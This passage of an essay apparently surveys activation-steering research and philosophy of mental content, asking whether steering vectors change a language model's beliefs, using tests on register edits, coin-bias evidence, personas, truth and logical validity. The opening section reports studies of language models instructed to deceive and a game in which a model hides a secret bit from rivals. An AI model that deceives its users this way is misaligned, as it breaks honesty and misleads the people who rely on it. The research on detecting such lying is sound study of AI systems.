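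A real edit may change the model's belief and also favor a word. We can estimate the two contributions using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "closed". Let B be the contribution of the changed belief and P the contribution of the push toward the word. If a lying model simply reverses what it believes, and the contributions add, then steering changes the log-odds by

honest: P + B

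lying: P − B

Suppose steering raises the probability of "closed" from 0.12 to 0.50 in the honest model (+2.0 in log-odds) and lowers it from 0.88 to 0.69 in the lying model (−1.2). Then B is 1.6 and P is 0.4, so most of the effect comes from the belief.

The test works only on a model that lies competently. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares several models' accuracy on true and false statements under different instructions. Under instructions to deceive, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain affirmative statements fell from 97 to 10 percent. Mistral-7B's fell only from 96 to 92 percent, so it mostly kept telling the truth. Gemma-2-2B's fell to 49 percent, about what guessing would produce. Even Llama was near chance on statements containing "or" whatever its instructions, so those statements would be useless for the test.

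Jayabahu's game with a secret bit comes close to the lying test. Changing a model's belief about the bit should strongly affect what it tells rivals, but steering along the direction that best tracked the bit had much less effect than steering along one that might have tracked only the answer. We would expect roughly this result if steering acted on the answer rather than on a belief about the bit.

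### An edited state that a model computes from

It is hard to list everything that should follow from a bridge being closed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task in which exactly one thing should follow from each state.

The task resembles moving a counter on a board with four squares. Each move takes the counter to another square and may turn it over, depending on the move and the square. The order of the moves doesn't affect where the counter ends up, but it can affect which side faces up. A model reads a list of moves and writes down the square and the side after each one. The eight combinations of square and side form a group. Shih and colleagues used two such groups, the quaternion group Q₈ and the dihedral group D₈, which have different rules for when the counter turns over.

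They trained a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights to write these records. They then took its activations at the token that gives the current side and used differences of means to find a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream. They call this subspace a register. They edited the register to match the opposite side without changing the text, so the record might still read "face up" when the register corresponded to "face down".

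If the next move turns the counter over, a model that relies on the text should write "face down", and one that relies on the edited register should write "face up". On new examples, the model's next answer agreed with the edited register 80% of the time for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. Edits in a random subspace of the same size, or outside the register, produced this agreement only about 2% of the time.

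A vector that made "face up" more likely could produce one such answer. To rule this out, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. If the new move leaves the counter's side unchanged, the model should write "face down". The model's answers matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.

They also inserted an activation from another text, in which the counter really was on the other side but a different outcome followed. With Q₈, the model applied the current move 80 percent of the time and reproduced the other text's outcome only 20 percent of the time. So the activation seems to supply a state that the model works from, rather than the outcome itself. Edits to a version of Mistral-7B trained in the same way had even more consistent effects, with agreement of 0.93 and 0.94.

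The edit seems to change which side the register stores, rather than just act as a command to reverse the next answer. Either explanation would fit the results in both groups, because turning the counter over now always reverses which side faces up after the next move. But for any given square, the edit from "face up" to "face down" is the opposite vector of the edit from "face down" to "face up". We would expect this if the register stores a side, whereas it would be strange for opposite vectors to stand for the same command.

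This is semantic tracking on a very small scale. The current state and the next move imply the next state, and the activations that represent them cause the model to write that next state. The register can also be wrong, since its value can differ from the side the moves actually lead to. However, the researchers trained the model to write the state in a known place, and the edited content is a single bit governed by a simple rule. The result shows that an edit can change what a model computes from, but it doesn't show that edits along truth directions usually do so.

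### A similar answer from a much larger push

Function vectors, which direct a model to perform a task, gave a different result. In the Q₈ task, one such vector produced the target state for 64.3 percent of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80 percent. But the vector was more than twice as large as the matching register edit, and at most 13.4 percent of its squared length was inside the register. Later layers might still have converted it into a change in the register.

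Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors recreate the state that a model is normally in when it performs a task. In one task, English-to-Spanish translation, a prompt with correct examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", leads a Llama model to translate the next word. Shuffling the translations, so that "dog" goes with "gato", removes the pattern. The researchers tried several ways of restoring the correct answer on the shuffled prompt. They compared each method's effect with that of copying in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

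| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts, so they didn't work by putting the model into its normal state at that layer. The normal activation had almost no effect there, which suggests that the model doesn't represent the task only at that layer and token. In other tests, the researchers added a function vector at one layer and subtracted it soon afterward. This removed the task-specific effect, so the vector had not yet set up a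 state that could last without it.

Another of their experiments resembles the lying test. They kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with them, and part of it remained tied to the original label. If the vector had represented which answer was correct, its effect should have reversed too.

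Truth directions may not share this weakness, since Marks and Tegmark's edits were much closer to the natural scale. The far larger shifts in *Inference-Time Intervention* are more worrying.

### How much evidence is a steered belief worth?

A belief should also change at a reasonable rate when new evidence arrives. Li, Wu and colleagues studied this using a coin of unknown bias. Someone who starts with no preference among the possible biases, and has seen k heads in n tosses, should predict heads on the next toss with probability

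p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. After one more head, the first prediction rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the belief's content and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they give a model various records of old tosses, follow each with the same number m of new tosses, and fit

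new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new. The weight is then

w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

Even without steering, models fall well short of this ideal. In nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights, 64 tosses written out one by one were worth between 20 and 53 new observations, and a summary of the same tosses was worth between 9 and 151. The largest models did no better than the smallest. It is therefore fairer to judge a steered model against its own response to written evidence than against an ideal observer.

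For the steering test, Li and colleagues computed the difference of means between records with 75 percent heads and records with 25 percent heads, and added this vector once, near the end of a record of 16 tosses. In both models with 8 billion weights, this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would, and sometimes more. They then added either 16 new tosses or a passage of the same length about a town library. The table gives the fraction of the change that remained.

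| Model | Steered, after 16 tosses | Written record, after 16 tosses | Steered, after library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.42 | 1.56 to 1.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 to 1.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.59 to 0.60 |

In the two smaller models, the new tosses removed most of the effect of steering, but the library passage did not. The vector had changed the prediction without making it as resistant to new tosses as a written record would have. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of steering lasted at least as well as the effect of a written record.

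The failure in the smaller models doesn't show that the steered state lacked the right content. Someone who believes a rumor that a coin favors heads may drop the belief after a few tails. She held it weakly, but it was still a belief about the coin.

A different result in Qwen3-8B is more troubling for the claim that steering changed a belief about the coin. Steering changed the model's prediction for the next toss, but had little effect when the model estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. As a proportion, this estimate moved by at most 0.05, compared with 0.21 for written records. A coherent belief about the coin should affect both answers. (In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate hardly responds to written records either, so the same comparison isn't informative.)

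Li and colleagues suggest that these models don't store the amount of evidence behind a belief, but estimate it from the text each time. A steered prediction has no text supporting it, so it soon gives way. Their other results fit this explanation. When models wrote down the counts before answering, 64 observations had the weight of 58 to 67, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. The researchers also failed to add weight to a short record with a vector taken from longer ones. Qwen3.8-27B may behave differently because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. But it is also newer and larger, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

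### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a more orderly relation between steering and evidence. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, some of which fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, and they also steered it toward or away from the persona. They modeled the log-odds of a fitting answer as

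log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are fitted to the data. On this account, steering changes how likely the model takes the persona to be before it sees any examples, and each example then counts as evidence. Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 cancels the −6. With m = 1 it takes 16 examples, and with m = 2 it takes 4.

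The equation's predictions correlated with the language model's average behavior at r = 0.98 on steering strengths that weren't used to set its parameters. A push toward one word can't easily explain this result, because "Yes" was the fitting answer for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. But the equation uses the probability of a fitting answer as the language model's degree of belief. The close match therefore shows that steering and examples combine as prior odds and evidence would, but it doesn't show that a belief produces the answers.

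The coin and persona results can be reconciled by looking at how long each vector was applied. Bigelow and colleagues left their vector in place while the model read the examples, whereas Li and colleagues added theirs once. When Li and colleagues kept theirs in place in Llama-3.1-8B, it also produced a constant shift in the log-odds, which new tosses didn't remove.

Bayes's rule also requires different behavior in the two tasks. If there are only two possibilities, such as having the persona or not, the prior log-odds remain a constant term however much evidence arrives, but when a coin's bias is unknown, each new toss reduces the influence of earlier ones. So in the persona task a constant shift behaves like a belief, while in the coin task it behaves like a bias that persists as tosses accumulate.

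Steering can also change how a model follows longer texts. In Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues' *Stories in Space* (2026), a model rated how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Steering toward one emotion changed how these ratings developed over the story, and the researchers could predict the effects from how the model's representations of related emotions were arranged. We would partly expect this if the steering vector represented happiness, since making a story seem happier should also make it seem less sad. However, the prediction relies on distances between representations, so a skeptic can cite the result too.

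### When truth changes judgments of logic

A steered state can also have effects that its content doesn't justify. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. For example, "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. So making a model take a conclusion to be true should not change whether it judges the argument valid.

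Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that the truth of a conclusion affects whether models judge the argument valid. They gave ten models arguments of this kind and separately asked them whether the conclusions were true. When it did not write out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61 percent of those with a false conclusion. It also wrongly accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions.

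The researchers then computed a difference-of-means vector from the model's verdicts of "true" and "false" and another from its verdicts of "valid" and "invalid". Steering with the truth vector flipped many judgments of validity, and steering with the validity vector flipped judgments of truth. The two kinds of vector had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.6, while the validity vector had a cosine of at most 0.13 with vectors for whether a request was harmless or whether one term was more general than another. Models and prompts with more similar truth and validity vectors tended to show a stronger bias toward believable conclusions.

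By the standard of semantic tracking, this is a failure, but psychologists have known for decades that people also often accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusions. If this disqualified a state from being a belief, people would have few beliefs. A fairer objection is that the vectors may represent something like approval of a statement or argument, since they came from the token just before the verdict and worked only in late layers. In that case, the edit could have changed the verdict without changing any belief about dogs.

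Other results show that truth and validity can be separated in these models. The researchers subtracted the average activation in the truth task from that in the validity task, and steered Qwen2.5-32B with the resulting vector. On a scale where 0 means that believability has no influence and 1 means that it decides every verdict, the bias fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and accuracy rose slightly. Letting the model write out its reasoning reduced the bias to 0.10, but the vector for truth could still flip its judgments of validity. So steering can produce a confusion that the model mostly avoids without steering.

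### Belief or acceptance?

Researchers can also implant false facts by training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared this with prompting and with editing the model. According to Li and colleagues' summary, how deeply a model holds an implanted fact depends on which method was used. The same tests could show whether steering changes a belief as thoroughly as any of these methods.

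A model might also be able to report a steered state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to models' activations and asked whether the models noticed an injected thought. The models sometimes identified the concept correctly. This further effect fits the vector's content, but that content is a concept rather than a proposition, so a model that reports a thought about bridges needn't believe that any bridge is closed.

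Even a state that supports all the right inferences might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that models instead have acceptances, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may privately doubt that her client is innocent but accept it during the trial, drawing conclusions from it and planning her case around it. Likewise, a model writing a story about a closed bridge can work out which road the characters will take.

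The lying test can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because someone can also lie about what she has only accepted. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the context, the practical stakes and the evidence. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. Researchers could steer a model toward "the bridge is closed" and then ask it for a quiz answer, a film scene and an ambulance route. If it says "closed" in the quiz but sends the ambulance over the bridge, it probably doesn't believe that the bridge is closed.

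High stakes can also make a believer more cautious, so a model that checks with the authorities before choosing the ambulance's route might still have the belief. As with the snow and the train, researchers should compare the steered model with an unsteered one that has read a notice about the closure. The notice should produce a belief that takes about as much contrary evidence to overturn as the steered state does. Otherwise researchers could mistake a weakly held belief for an acceptance.

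## Can content explain behavior if use, history or surroundings fix it?

The bridge tests look for effects that a state should have if it means that the bridge is closed. On some theories, though, those effects give the state its meaning, so explaining them by the meaning may be circular. On other theories, meaning depends on the state's history or on the world around the model. These theories avoid the circularity, but they make it hard to see how meaning could affect what the model writes next.

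### When effects fix the meaning

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its typical causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that typically makes people wince or cry out. In *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, Beebee (2017) argues that if functionalism is true, mental properties have no effects, even if Kim's exclusion argument can be answered. She calls this the Causal Role Problem.

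To test whether a property is causally relevant to an effect, Beebee starts by asking whether the effect would have happened without it. If John says hello in an unusually jaunty way, his jauntiness is relevant to Jane's surprise but not to her reply, since she would have replied anyway.

However, some properties pass this test without causing anything. Suppose Jagbir smiles at Jake and he smiles back. She then also has the property of smiling or climbing Everest. If she had lacked it, she wouldn't have been smiling, so Jake wouldn't have smiled. Yet nobody would count this property as a cause of his smile. Interventionism doesn't exclude it, because in practice anyone who wanted to change whether Jagbir had the property would make her smile or stop smiling. The test needs a further restriction, and Beebee thinks any plausible one will also exclude properties defined by their effects.

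To show why, she invents the property of being a "letter-maker". Something has this property if it is in a state that typically makes a letter appear on her computer screen, and her presence at the computer typically helps to cause that state. Her pet, Fang, walks across the desk looking for affection, steps on the "k" key and so becomes a letter-maker. The pressure of Fang's paw makes a "k" appear, and being a letter-maker isn't a further cause.

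This case is harder for functionalists than the sleeping pill's dormitive virtue. They might distinguish pain from a dormitive virtue by saying that pain has typical causes as well as effects, and that it doesn't guarantee any particular behavior. But a letter-maker also has typical causes, and Fang could have trodden on a different key.

Suppose researchers adjust a vector until it makes a model answer "TRUE", and call it a truth direction for that reason. If they then say the model answered "TRUE" because the vector meant "true", they have said only that a vector that produces this answer produced it.

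Philip Pettit, whose view Beebee discusses, thinks that functional states avoid the problem because several connections define them. For example, explaining a model's expectation of a late train by its belief that it snowed connects the expectation with the weather reports that usually produce that belief. Beebee answers that a property can be informative in this way without being a cause.

She doesn't think this would be a disaster. The event we call a pain still causes the wince, though not because it is a pain. Citing the pain also rules out other explanations, such as that the person was acting or wanted sympathy. Similarly, if we say a model called a bridge open because it took the bridge to be closed and was lying, we rule out an honest mistake.

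Beebee adds that thinking in terms of beliefs lets us influence people whose brains we can't adjust directly. If Sally is dawdling because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, but it leaves in twenty minutes, we can show her the timetable. This reason for thinking in terms of beliefs is weaker for language models, because researchers can adjust the vectors directly. But they usually find those vectors by sorting statements by content, so they still depend on content.

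The Causal Role Problem, like Kim's argument, applies to geometry as much as to content. David Lewis, whose account of events Beebee adopts, thought that a pain is essentially a firing of neurons, but that if "firing" and "neuron" also stand for roles, we have to look for something more physical. An activation's being 3.1 consists partly in how the circuits process the bits, so if properties defined by roles have no effects, being 3.1 has none either.

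### Does use come before content?

In *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, Bernache (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about theories on which a state's effects fix what it represents. A frog, for example, snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. On an output theory like Ruth Millikan's, the brain state that triggers the snap might mean that there is food in front of the frog, because this state made earlier frogs snap, which helped them eat and reproduce.

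Bernache objects that the state had to do this job before it meant anything, so its meaning is a by-product of the processes that make the frog snap and can't explain why the state does the job. The objection doesn't depend on meanings being abstract, vague or disputed.

The circularity argument is convincing for the snaps that gave the state its meaning. Today's snap isn't one of them, so citing the meaning to explain it isn't circular. But if meaning played no part in causing the earlier snaps, and the same mechanism produces today's, it is unclear what meaning adds to the explanation.

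Robert Cummins and colleagues think learning shows that content can come before use. Training changes a network's weights because its early outputs are errors. They think this makes sense only if the network is learning to respond to what its input patterns already mean. Bernache replies that an output can be an error simply because the network is supposed to produce a different one. The basic training of language models supports this reply. A prediction counts as poor when it gives a low probability to the token that came next, and that calculation doesn't depend on whether an activation misrepresented anything.

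### Evidence from what activates the state

We can avoid the circle more easily if we have evidence of a state's content that doesn't come from its effects. A difference of means provides some evidence of this kind, because researchers calculate it before they steer anything. If adding it then makes the model answer "TRUE", they have learned something that their definition didn't guarantee. This isn't so if they optimized the vector to produce that answer.

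The matching circuit met three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding, one of the philosophers who analyzed that circuit, has proposed the same criteria for a language model's activations.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information with the formula

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is our uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If half of a set of statements are true, our uncertainty about whether a given one is true is 1 bit. Suppose that an activation is above a threshold for 90 percent of the true statements and 10 percent of the false ones. Knowing whether it is above the threshold leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so this fact carries 0.53 bits of information about truth. We can calculate this without looking at any of the model's answers.

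Steering can test whether a model uses the information in its activations, but the model has to use it in the right way. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who uses the map to soak up spilled milk isn't using that information. To show that the model uses the information, an edit to the activations should change how the model treats statements as true or false, not just garble its text.

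Evidence from inputs keeps a content explanation from being empty, but it doesn't fully answer Beebee, because letter-makers also have typical causes. A theory escapes her argument only if effects play no part in fixing content. On Fodor's theory, for example, a state means "zebra" if zebras cause it and other things that cause it, such as painted mules, do so only because zebras do. The state's effects are not part of this definition. But Fodor then has to explain how a state caused by zebras comes to have effects appropriate to zebras.

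The hardest criterion to apply to a truth direction is that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Suppose a model's activation for "People use only ten percent of their brains" is on the side of the threshold where true statements usually are. The model has misrepresented the statement if that side means "true", but it may be right if that side means "widely believed". The activation can carry information about both properties, and it affects the answer in the same way whichever meaning we assign to it.

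Yetman discusses a real example of this difficulty. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with 72 to 97 percent accuracy, but the probes did much worse on negated versions of the statements, sometimes worse than chance. Yetman concludes that the activations can still carry information about truth, through some other feature that usually goes with it. This seems right, but it means a state can carry information about truth without meaning "true". To decide whether the state represents truth or the other feature, we need to know what it is supposed to track, and one place to look is its history.

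### Identical networks with different contents

If history or surroundings fix content, two systems can be exactly alike inside and still represent different things. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. When a woman on Earth thinks that water is wet, she is thinking about H₂O, while her double on Twin Earth is thinking about XYZ, even if neither knows any chemistry. (We have to ignore the H₂O in human bodies.) Their thoughts have different wide contents, but both women reach for a glass when they are thirsty.

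The same could happen with language models. Suppose a company trains a model on the records of a real mountain railway. A novelist has invented a railway and written records for it that, by coincidence, match the real ones word for word. Another company trains a model on the novelist's records, starting from the same random weights and presenting the text in the same order. The two models end up with identical weights.

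If history fixes content, a state in one model may represent that a real train was late, while the corresponding state in the other is at most about a fictional train. But the models give the same answers to the same prompts, and adding the same vector changes those answers by the same amount. The difference in content therefore doesn't affect the next token. Like the meanings in Weslake's calculator, content fixed by history may not cause the answer.

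Egan describes a similar pair of visual systems. Visua, on Earth, calculates depth from the differences between images on the two retinas, and its states correlate with the edges of objects. Twin Visua does the same calculations with the same hardware on a planet where light behaves differently, so its states correlate with shadows. Egan imagines a textbook for both planets in which the system represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. We could likewise say that both railway models represent that the train was late according to the records. This shared content is a better candidate for explaining why the models give the same answers than the content that differs.

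However, behavior that is the same under one description can differ under another. Putnam's earthling drinks H₂O, while her double drinks XYZ. Only one of the two railway models can help a passenger catch a train, because in the other case there is no train. Wide content may help explain such differences, even though it doesn't explain any difference in the models' words.

### Dretske on why the wiring is there

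Dretske thought that content explains why a state came to have its effects. Grzankowski (2024) presents this idea in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, using Dretske's example of a thermostat. As a room cools, a strip made of two metals bends, closes a circuit and turns on the boiler. The cooling and bending explain why the boiler came on at that moment, and Dretske called this kind of cause a triggering cause. A structuring cause explains why the bending of the strip turns on a boiler at all, which in this case is that an engineer connected the two because the strip's shape indicates the temperature.

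In an animal, learning can do the engineer's job. Suppose a certain brain state usually occurs when there is fruit overhead. When the animal reaches up in this state, it often gets something to eat, and the reward strengthens the connection between the state and reaching. The connection forms because the state indicates fruit. On Dretske's view, the state thereby comes to represent fruit, and what it represents helps explain why it makes the animal reach.

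The soprano's case is different because the glass's tendency to shatter at high notes doesn't come from anything high notes have meant.

Bernache's point about use and content raises a problem for this account too. The brain state didn't represent fruit until learning had given it a function, so the connection formed because of the information the state carried, not because of its content. Dretske could answer that the state's content just is this information, together with the history that put it to use. Content then explains why the state is connected to reaching, but it still doesn't help to move the animal's arm today.

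This doesn't make structuring causes mysterious. As Grzankowski notes, we can ask what would have happened without them, just as we can with other causes. If the strip's shape had not depended on temperature, the engineer would have used something else, and the strip's bending wouldn't have turned on the boiler.

### Does training do the same job?

Training could connect a model's states to its answers in much the same way. Suppose that an activation a is 1 after true statements and −1 after false ones, and that a weight w determines how it affects the answer:

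P("TRUE") = 1 / (1 + e^−wa)

After each training example, the weight changes by

Δw = η(y − P("TRUE"))a

Here η is the size of the training step, and y is 1 if the text continues with "TRUE" and 0 if it continues with "FALSE". The weight starts at 0, so the model initially gives both answers a probability of 0.5. With η = 0.1, a true statement labeled "TRUE" changes the weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. A false statement labeled "FALSE" changes it by 0.1 × (−0.5) × (−1), which is also 0.05. As these changes add up, the activation increasingly determines the answer. If the labels had nothing to do with the activation, about half of the changes would be negative, and the weight would stay near 0.

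The activation affects the answer because it correlated with the labels during training, which is the kind of explanation Dretske wanted. But if the texts label popular misconceptions "TRUE", training will favor an activation that tracks popular belief.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think later training can do better. In their view, a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected the state for doing so. Companies fine-tune chatbots (train them further) partly to give accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so this training can select states because they carry information about the world. Human graders can reward only what they believe is accurate, though, so shared misconceptions could survive this stage too. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative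 about training on text prediction alone, and think it is most likely to be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

Evolution relies on random mutations, while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces errors. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes give a system's parts something they are supposed to do. The difference matters even less for Dretske's account, since the animal that learned to reach for fruit didn't rely on random mutation either.

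### What does an injected vector inherit?

Even if training gives a model's states content, an experimenter's edit produces a state without its usual causes. If someone bends a thermostat's strip with pliers in a warm room and the boiler comes on, it seems natural to say that the thermostat wrongly represents the room as cold. The strip's shape still has the job the engineer gave it, whatever bent it. By the same reasoning, an edited activation has the content that training gave to activations of that kind.

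In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) mentions that magnetic stimulation from outside the head can similarly change an intermediate step of the brain's processing without changing the steps before it. Shea treats this as an exception to how the brain normally gets from one step to the next. The later steps may still respond to the altered state as they usually would, and researchers who steer a model rely on its later steps doing the same.

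The edited activation, h + αv, inherits content in this way, but the vector v does not. The vector is a difference between two averages, so the model may never have had it as an activation, and training gave it no function by itself. Its history is outside the model. Researchers chose it because it correlates with truth, much as the engineer chose the strip because it correlates with temperature.

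The edited activation must also be of a kind that training gave a function. Shih and colleagues' edits to the register probably meet this condition, since they set it to values it takes in ordinary examples. Li and colleagues' shifts of fifteen standard deviations probably don't. Yetman describes another very large edit, in which researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value. The model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, as the feature's content would lead us to expect. But it also claimed to be the bridge, which representing the bridge doesn't explain.

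### Explaining success and failure

Shea thinks content explains why a system succeeds or fails. Suppose researchers steer a model to treat a bridge as closed, and a driver follows its directions. If the bridge is open, the driver makes a needless detour, but if it happens to be closed, she avoids being turned back. The vectors and the words are the same in both cases, so to explain the difference we also have to say whether the model represented the bridge correctly.

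On Shea's theory, a system has content only if it has a "task function". This is an outcome that the system produces in a range of conditions, and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has tended to preserve because of its good consequences. The system's internal states must also correlate with the relevant parts of the world or share their structure, and the system must use these relations to produce the outcome. Shea adds that citing such a state is more informative than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", since the state's relation to the world gives us a reason to expect it to be correct.

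A rifle doesn't meet these conditions. Saying that the firing pin's movement represents that someone has pulled the trigger would only relabel one step in a simple causal chain. By contrast, a rat can find its way to food from many starting points and by many routes. Its limb movements are hard to interpret on their own, and the pattern appears only when we relate them to the rat's surroundings. Similarly, a language model might learn from a news report or a table that a bridge is closed, and direct different drivers along different roads. We can bring all of these cases together by citing what the model represents, which is that the bridge is closed.

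Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, whose argument Bernache discusses, think that a representation's being correct can cause a system to succeed. They consider internal maps, which represent things by sharing their structure. Changing a map changes what a system does, but whether the system then succeeds depends on how well the map fits the world. Bernache objects that the success of any mechanism depends on its fit with the world. For example, the tread on a tire suits some roads and not others, and we can restore its grip by changing either the tread or the road. This doesn't make the tread a representation of the road. Fit therefore matters to success, but so far nothing shows that it matters because it is representational.

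Shea holds that content is relevant to explanation in Jackson and Pettit's sense, where a property can ensure an effect without producing it. He takes no position on whether content is a cause.

A correct representation doesn't always lead to success, either. Yetman points out that someone who always misreads a good map will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. A model can reliably mislead a driver because it correctly represents which bridge is closed. To predict the outcome, we need to know both whether the representation is correct and how the system uses it. And in most steering experiments, researchers measure a change in the probability of an answer rather than success. Shea's account doesn't give wide content any role in producing that change.

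### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks that we can explain even a system's success without treating content as part of the theory. She distinguishes mathematical content from what she calls cognitive content. To guide the hand to a cup, the brain may subtract the hand's position from the cup's. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port can set a course by the same subtraction. Under the mathematical description, the mechanism's states represent vectors and their difference wherever we find it.

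Cognitive contents, such as "the position of the cup", connect the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain. Egan calls them an "intentional gloss" and thinks we choose them partly for convenience. In her story about the textbook, sales on Earth fall because readers find "edgedows" awkward and need an appendix to translate them back into edges. The textbook's account of the mechanism is no less accurate, but readers get less direct answers to their questions.

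Applied to steering, the theory would include the model's arithmetic and the fact that certain activations usually occur with true statements. Calling v a truth direction would be a gloss that helps us see why the arithmetic produces useful answers. Egan's view is attractive partly because the mathematical theory predicts what the model will do in any environment, including ones where its answers are useless. The view also helps explain the case of the statement that people use ten percent of their brains. If a model's training doesn't determine whether a state is supposed to track truth or popular belief, then plausibly we call the state mistaken only because we are interested in truth.

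Shea replies that a system's surroundings are as real as its internal properties, so they can help determine what it represents. He also argues that relations to the world, task functions and suitable internal processes tend to occur together for natural reasons. If so, we can expect a system with some of these features to have the others. Someone who accepts all this but won't call the states "representations" disagrees with him only about terminology.

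Egan's theory also includes general facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in light often mark the edges of objects. She and Shea therefore agree about much of what explains success, but disagree about whether what a state represents depends on our interests. Where training clearly favored one job for a state, Shea's view seems more plausible, because we can be wrong about what the job was.

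### Do language models have any content?

Much of the evidence that language models have states with content comes from Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could then predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

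The probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves, without the model computing it. To test this, researchers edited the activations for particular squares. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board couldn't occur in a legal game.

Yetman describes an experiment that makes it unlikely that the model memorized many sequences of moves. Researchers retrained the model on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on ordinary games. Its moves were legal 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for the original. A table of memorized games would have failed on many positions the model had never seen.

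Later researchers found that the model represents a square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, and that adding a vector could change this representation from "yours" to "mine". This is activation steering, and the state it changes meets all three of Harding's criteria. It carries information about the square, the model uses that information to choose legal moves, and after the edit it misrepresents the game so far. The moves determine who holds the square, and training favored states that tracked this, so we don't have to choose a standard of correctness to suit our interests.

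Even in this simple case, the representation doesn't fully explain the model's moves. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that the model partly relies on thousands of narrow rules. Yetman adds that late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, the model often selects its move before it has computed the board.

Text about trains and bridges records the world less directly than a list of moves records a game. Some critics conclude that a model trained only on text can't represent anything beyond it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a fall in pressure causes both. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. They argue that adding a camera or a robot body to a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states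 to be about the world. In their view, that depends on whether training selected those states for carrying information about the world.

None of this shows that models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think a believer also needs stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence that models have them inconclusive. Yetman leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text.

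A model's contents may also not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because models learn so differently from people, they may track features of the world that we have no words for. A "truth direction" might represent a mixture of being true, being widely believed and being the kind of thing a reliable author would write. If so, when steering along it also changes judgments of logical validity, the vector may be having exactly the effects we should expect from its content, and the only mistake is calling that content "truth". But this explanation requires evidence of the content other than those effects, such as which statements normally produce the state.
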